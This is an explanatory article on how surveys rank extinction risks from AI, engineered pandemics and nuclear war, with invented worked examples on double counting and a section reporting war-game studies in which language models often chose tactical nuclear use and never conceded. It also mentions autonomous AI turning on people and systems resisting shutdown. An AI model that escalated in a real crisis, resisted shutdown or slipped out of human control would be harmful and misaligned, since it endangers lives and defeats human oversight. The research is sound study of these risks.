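People who think AI could end the world are more likely to make a career of preventing it, attend a summit about it and answer a survey on it. The 59 safety leaders are an extreme case, but the tournament's experts were also unusual. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may still be right, since people may join such a movement because they find its arguments convincing, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately.

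The wording of a question can affect estimates even more. In a survey of the public, the institute asked some people for the risk of extinction as a percentage and others for the odds, such as "1 in 1,000", and gave each group different examples of familiar risks. The median answer was 5% among people asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million among those asked for odds. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among experts, because they often had firm views already, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities, but the institute hadn't tested either group.

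Experts can be inconsistent too. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers it surveyed about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and others about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median answers were 5% for AI in general and 10% for loss of control, even though loss of control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome and so can't be more likely than the total. A vivid cause apparently makes an outcome seem more likely, even to people who work with statistics.

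Seeing earlier estimates may also have moved participants' answers closer to them. The background material for the tournament's AI questions listed seven previous forecasts, four of which were 5%, so participants with no firm view could have started from that number.

#### Very small probabilities

People have little practice at telling a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, and they get almost no feedback when they are wrong. In the tournament, seven of the 163 people who estimated the risk of extinction from AI put it at exactly zero, and ten of 161 did the same for nuclear war. They probably meant "too small to bother with", which could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Taken literally, a zero would mean that no evidence could change their minds.

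Waiting until 2100 won't settle much either. If humanity survives AI, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts 97%. The ratio is

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

so survival would favour the superforecasters by only about 3%. Earlier events would have to do most of the work of showing who was right.

The choice of average also matters. If nine people put a risk at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 30%, the median is 0.01% but the mean is about 3%, three hundred times as high. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, which is useful if the tenth person is careless but can hide a valid warning if that person knows something the others don't. The medians in the tournament's table therefore don't show how strongly the minority disagreed. Individual estimates of AI risk vary so widely that using means instead of medians would make the group figures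 much higher.

### Whether any survey separates misuse from autonomy

Most of these figures combine AI misuse risk and AI autonomy risk. The tournament's participants estimated the chance that AI would *cause* a catastrophe or extinction, and their written arguments covered everything from biological and nuclear weapons to systems that resist being switched off. An epidemic that a terrorist planned with a chatbot could reasonably count under AI, engineered pathogens or both, so adding the two figures might count some deaths twice.

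A survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland comes closer to separating AI misuse from AI autonomy risk. Scribner's chart of the results gives the estimated chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 as 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. These figures don't cleanly compare autonomy with misuse, because an AI with dangerous capabilities could use them for its own ends or for a criminal's. The "catastrophic harm" in the survey is also presumably much milder than the death of a tenth of humanity, since the experts gave it about a one in five chance of happening within five years.

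The 2026 panel gave causes only for the smaller disasters. When forecasters explained how AI might kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, they most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They mentioned deliberate weaponisation by humans less often, at the same rate as transport accidents. An infrastructure error involves neither misuse nor an AI pursuing its own goal, while a cyberattack could involve either.

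Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, while the group leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. Several said they had answered according to which problems were neglected, and one attendee pointed out that widely read papers circulated for the summit had argued for this shift. Their answers therefore don't mean that they thought a human takeover more likely than an AI takeover.

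The two epidemic studies give the clearest numbers for misuse alone, roughly a fivefold to sevenfold increase in a yearly risk that starts well below 1%. The closest estimate for autonomy alone is the 10% that researchers gave AI Impacts for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control. These estimates can't be compared, because an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is a very different outcome from the permanent end of human control. A fair comparison would need the same people to estimate the chance of extinction by the same date in two cases, one in which a person chose the killing and one in which nobody did, but none of these surveys collected those estimates.

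## How the ranking depends on what is counted

Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI overlap as routes to extinction because AI could cause either of the other two. A person might use AI to make a pathogen. An autonomous AI might release one, as in *AI 2027*, or a government might launch nuclear weapons after an AI system misread a radar signal. Forecasters have to decide which risk to count such cases under, and that decision can change which risk ranks highest.

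### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. Each is the chance, out of 10,000, that humanity dies out this century by one route, and the routes do not overlap.

| Route to extinction | Chance per 10,000 | Weapon | Technology | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People release a pathogen made without AI | 10 | Pathogen | Biology alone | People |
| People release a pathogen made with AI | 30 | Pathogen | AI | People |
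| An autonomous AI uses a pathogen | 20 | Pathogen | AI | AI |
| An autonomous AI uses other means | 20 | Other | AI | AI |
| Nuclear war without AI | 5 | Nuclear | Nuclear alone | People |

Three experts who agreed on every row could still publish different rankings, depending on how they grouped the risks. Grouping by weapon puts pathogens first at 60 in 10,000, ahead of an AI's other methods at 20 and nuclear weapons at 5. Grouping by technology puts AI first at 70, ahead of biology alone at 10 and nuclear weapons alone at 5. Grouping by who decides to kill puts people first at 45, ahead of AI systems at 40. The total is 85 in 10,000, or 0.85%, in all three groupings.

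If a survey asked them about each danger separately, they would give 60 for pathogens, 70 for AI and 5 for nuclear war. Those answers add up to 135, because the 50 for pathogens that involve AI appears twice. Subtracting it once gives the right total:

60 + 70 + 5 − 50 = 85

Readers of real surveys usually can't make this correction, because the organisers seldom ask how large the overlap is.

People's lead over AI systems is also fragile. If the chance assigned to a pathogen that people make with AI were 20 instead of 30, AI systems would lead by 40 to 35. That chance depends on how much AI helps people make such a pathogen, which experiments have barely measured for the skilled scientists most able to do harm.

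The size of a category also doesn't show how much safer the world would be without it. Some people who used AI to make a pathogen might have managed without it. If that were true for 10 of the 30 chances in 10,000, removing AI would reduce the risk of extinction by 60 chances rather than 70. Similarly, an autonomous AI that couldn't use a pathogen might find another weapon. If that were true for 15 of the 20 chances, perfect protection against pathogens would reduce the risk by 45 chances rather than 60.

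### AI and nuclear war

The example leaves out nuclear wars that AI helps to start. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could trigger one by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. Such a war would count as a nuclear risk if classified by weapon, an AI risk if classified by technology, and a human risk if classified by who made the decision. It would fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural category better than misuse or autonomy.

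AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war through its effects on warning systems, the speed of decisions and deterrence. An AI warning system that compared several kinds of sensor might have recognised the sunlight on clouds that Stanislav Petrov's system mistook for missiles, but it might also make new kinds of mistake that its operators didn't know to look for. Faster analysis could give a leader more time to think, or lead both sides to expect faster answers. Armed forces already use AI to save time in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that an American system called Maven gave commanders in the war against Iran information within minutes that had once taken hours or days.

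AI's effect on deterrence is harder to judge. Besides making submarines easier to find, AI might make threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that people find a nuclear threat more credible if it is backed by an automated system, because humans then have less control. A credible threat may prevent an attack, but giving up control also removes a chance to stop a mistake.

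#### Whether people would question the advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). These promises offer less protection if the humans in charge simply accept what a computer recommends, a habit known as automation bias.

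Kahn and her colleagues tested for overreliance on algorithms with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less prone than the public to trust the algorithm too much, which suggests that military education may help. But the task was hypothetical and did not involve nuclear weapons, and cadets' answers to a twelve-minute survey are weak evidence of how a president would act with a few minutes to decide whether to launch.

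Trusting a machine too little can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. A rule that people must always overrule the computer when in doubt would therefore also be unsafe.

#### War games with AI players

In a war game, players act as governments in an invented crisis. Researchers have begun giving those roles to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested five early models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

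Payne's games were longer and more detailed. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, and sometimes a model played against itself. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose their real action from a list of 30, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level. Tactical weapons are for use on a battlefield, while a strategic strike would hit the enemy's homeland.

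| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one to imitate accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once. No player in any game chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when losing badly.

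GPT-5.2's behaviour depended on whether the game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won, but with one it used them every time and won 75% of games. Every game had a winner, so a player willing to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing could do well, which may not be true in a real nuclear war.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let the AI players choose their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goal a model is given may matter more than any tendency to escalate it acquired in training. But League and Dawson played only a few games under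 each set of rules. They also let players write their own moves instead of picking from a list, and they can't tell which difference from Payne's games mattered.

They report that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. But in Payne's main results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides sent some nuclear signal, such as an alert or a demonstration.

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington research institute) and the AI company Scale AI tested many more decisions. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about 151 situations, half of them crises that might escalate, with real countries in the leading role. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

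Part of the gap between these results and Payne's comes from the number of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at some point in

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%

of such games. That is still far below the 64% to 86% in the table, so the models also behaved differently when an opponent kept pushing back and they could lose. (The two studies also used mostly different models, all of which newer ones have since replaced.)

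When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same multiple-choice question about a crisis five times, it gave five identical answers only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. This isn't necessarily a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

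An adviser whose recommendation can change when someone asks again is dangerous in a crisis, whatever it recommends on average. But none of these studies estimates how much AI changes the chance of a real nuclear war. They don't show what a human leader would do with the advice, and Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts for comparison. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that armed forces should use such games only as stress tests to find out how AI advisers fail, not as a basis for plans or policy. In an open-ended game, a model may determine both what a side attempts and whether the attempt succeeds, so its mistakes can become facts in the simulation.

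If AI doubled the chance of extinction by nuclear war, the total in the worked example would rise only from 85 to 90. That increase is a tenth of the 50 that comes from pathogens involving AI. The same effect could matter much more for the risk of global catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, so doubling that chance would add more than the entire risk they assigned to AI.

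### How three assessments sort the risks

According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the Lancet commission had no past extinctions to model, so it relied on figures from the 2022 forecasting tournament when it gave nuclear war and malicious AI its "extinction potential" label. But the tournament's question about AI was not limited to misuse. In the worked example, the commission's label would cover the 30 for people who make a pathogen with AI, while the tournament's question would cover all 70. The commission therefore applied a figure for AI as a whole to a threat it described as misuse.

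The commission's list has a separate entry for natural pandemics and counts pathogens made with AI under malicious AI, but it has no obvious place for a biological weapon that a state laboratory made without AI. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it judged them too unlikely this century, but it left out mirror life because nobody can quantify the danger yet. Readers who see only the list can't tell which of these reasons explains an omission.

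In a 2025 review of research on human extinction, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed each danger separately and didn't rank them. He described three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe: people could use it to fight more destructive wars or it could contribute to military escalation, it could speed up dangerous sciences such as biotechnology, or people could lose control of a very capable system. He considered loss of control the route most directly linked to extinction. The other two overlap with nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so only loss of control is distinctively an AI risk.

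Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that a pathogen would most plausibly cause extinction in combination with other disasters, and that nuclear war would mainly weaken humanity's ability to cope with later ones. Such combinations complicate any ranking. If a nuclear war destroyed the world's vaccine factories and an engineered disease then killed the survivors, neither would have been enough by itself, and the extinction could reasonably be attributed to either.

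RAND made a broader assessment for the US government in 2024, after Congress passed a law requiring one. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It describes AI first as amplifying other risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, and then as a possible cause of social breakdown or human disempowerment. It plots "AI's effects on existing risks" separately from an AI with the wrong goals, and natural pandemics separately from deliberate ones.

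Willis and colleagues compared the dangers by how far the damage would reach and how good the evidence was, not by probability. They found that published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They found little experimental evidence or rigorous modelling for AI. Researchers have since done many more experiments on AI systems, but mostly to test whether the systems can do harm or misbehave, not how likely a catastrophe is. Willis and colleagues also wrote that ecological damage from a nuclear war could cause human extinction, whereas the researchers in RAND's 2025 study of AI expected some people to survive.

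| Assessment | Where a pathogen made with AI belongs | Where an AI with its own goals belongs | Order of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet commission | Malicious AI | No entry | Malicious AI and nuclear war above the rest |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Biology and AI | AI | No overall order |
| Willis and colleagues | Pandemics, made worse by AI | AI | By reach and evidence, not probability |

Another global risks report, for 2026, categorizes the risks differently. It examines five major threats, one of which is the use of AI in military decisions, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025). The danger from AI in that report therefore falls mostly within the area that nuclear experts study.

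### Why the likeliest risk may not come first

A government or charity with money to spend needs to know how much risk the money would remove. If *R* is the size of a risk and *f* is the share of it that a project would prevent, the benefit is

*R* × *f*

Suppose that $1 billion could prevent 1% of the AI risk in the worked example, or 20% of the nuclear risk. Spending it on AI would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.7 chances in 10,000 (1% of 70), and spending it on nuclear weapons would reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000 (20% of 5). The money should then go to reducing nuclear risk, even though AI is fourteen times as likely to cause extinction in this example. The answer could reverse with a different *f*, which is just as hard to estimate as *R*.

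Whether a project can work depends on the danger. Willis and colleagues list shelters, food stockpiles and fewer warheads for nuclear war, and faster development of vaccines and treatments for pandemics. For AI they list safer systems, human oversight and the ability to undo harmful changes. But they mark recovery from an AI disaster "not applicable", because the possible disasters were too uncertain to plan for. This is an argument for spending on AI before anything goes wrong. The "not applicable" rating is a little too pessimistic, though, since stored food would help the survivors of a pandemic whether or not an AI had started it.

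Neglect matters because the first money spent on a problem usually pays for the best ideas. This may be why the tournament's superforecasters would have spent a small extra sum on AI risk, but would have put preventing nuclear war first if nothing had yet been spent on any of the risks. The advantage of neglect shrinks as spending grows, and spending on AI safety has changed since 2022, so their advice may no longer apply.

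Timing can also matter more than size. A risk that may arrive in five years needs attention before an equally large one fifty years away, because people will have later chances to deal with the distant one and will know more by then. But some opportunities disappear. For example, scientists can agree not to make mirror bacteria only while nobody has made them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends asking whether the evidence that would settle a dispute is likely to arrive before it is too late to change course. That evidence might come too late for AI that can improve itself.

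People also disagree about what the money should achieve. Obesity had the largest burden of the 15 lower-tier threats by the Lancet commission's measure of avoidable ill health, at 23.1 billion years of healthy life, more than twice the figure for malicious AI. Dockrill cautions against adding these burdens together, because one person's illness can count under several threats, much as one pandemic can count under both AI and biology. The measure also stops in 2100. Someone who thinks the greatest loss in extinction is the generations that would never live will rank a small chance of extinction above a much larger burden of ordinary disease, and better forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

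#### Measures that reduce several risks

A defence against pathogens can work regardless of who made the pathogen or whether AI helped them. Air filters and early detection could therefore reduce the risks in three of the five rows in the worked example, while checks on the users of AI systems would mainly reduce the risk in one. The effects in the next table are invented too.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Chances removed per 10,000 |
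|---|---|---|
| Checks on AI users | Prevent half of the cases in which people make a pathogen with AI | 15 |
| Filters and early detection | Prevent a third of extinctions by any pathogen | 20 |
| Better training and control of AI | Prevent half of extinctions by autonomous AI | 20 |
| Abolishing nuclear weapons | Prevents all extinctions by nuclear war | 5 |

In this example, protecting against disease would do as much good as controlling AI better, although pathogens without AI account for only 10 of the 85. The two measures together would remove about 37 rather than 40, because both would prevent some of the same cases of an AI using a pathogen. Double counting can therefore exaggerate the benefits of prevention as well as the risks.

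The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula that shows why several modest measures can be worth combining:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The threat is whoever or whatever might do harm, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it, and the consequence is the damage. AI could raise all three. The formula multiplies them, so raising each by a fifth would increase the risk by 73% (1.2^3 ≈ 1.73), and cutting each by a fifth would almost halve it (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51). The formula also treats the three as independent, which is reasonable for a natural disease but not for a capable adversary. An autonomous AI that found people well protected against pathogens could turn to another weapon. Filters and vaccines would therefore probably remove fewer than 20 chances, while better control of the AI would work against every weapon it might choose.
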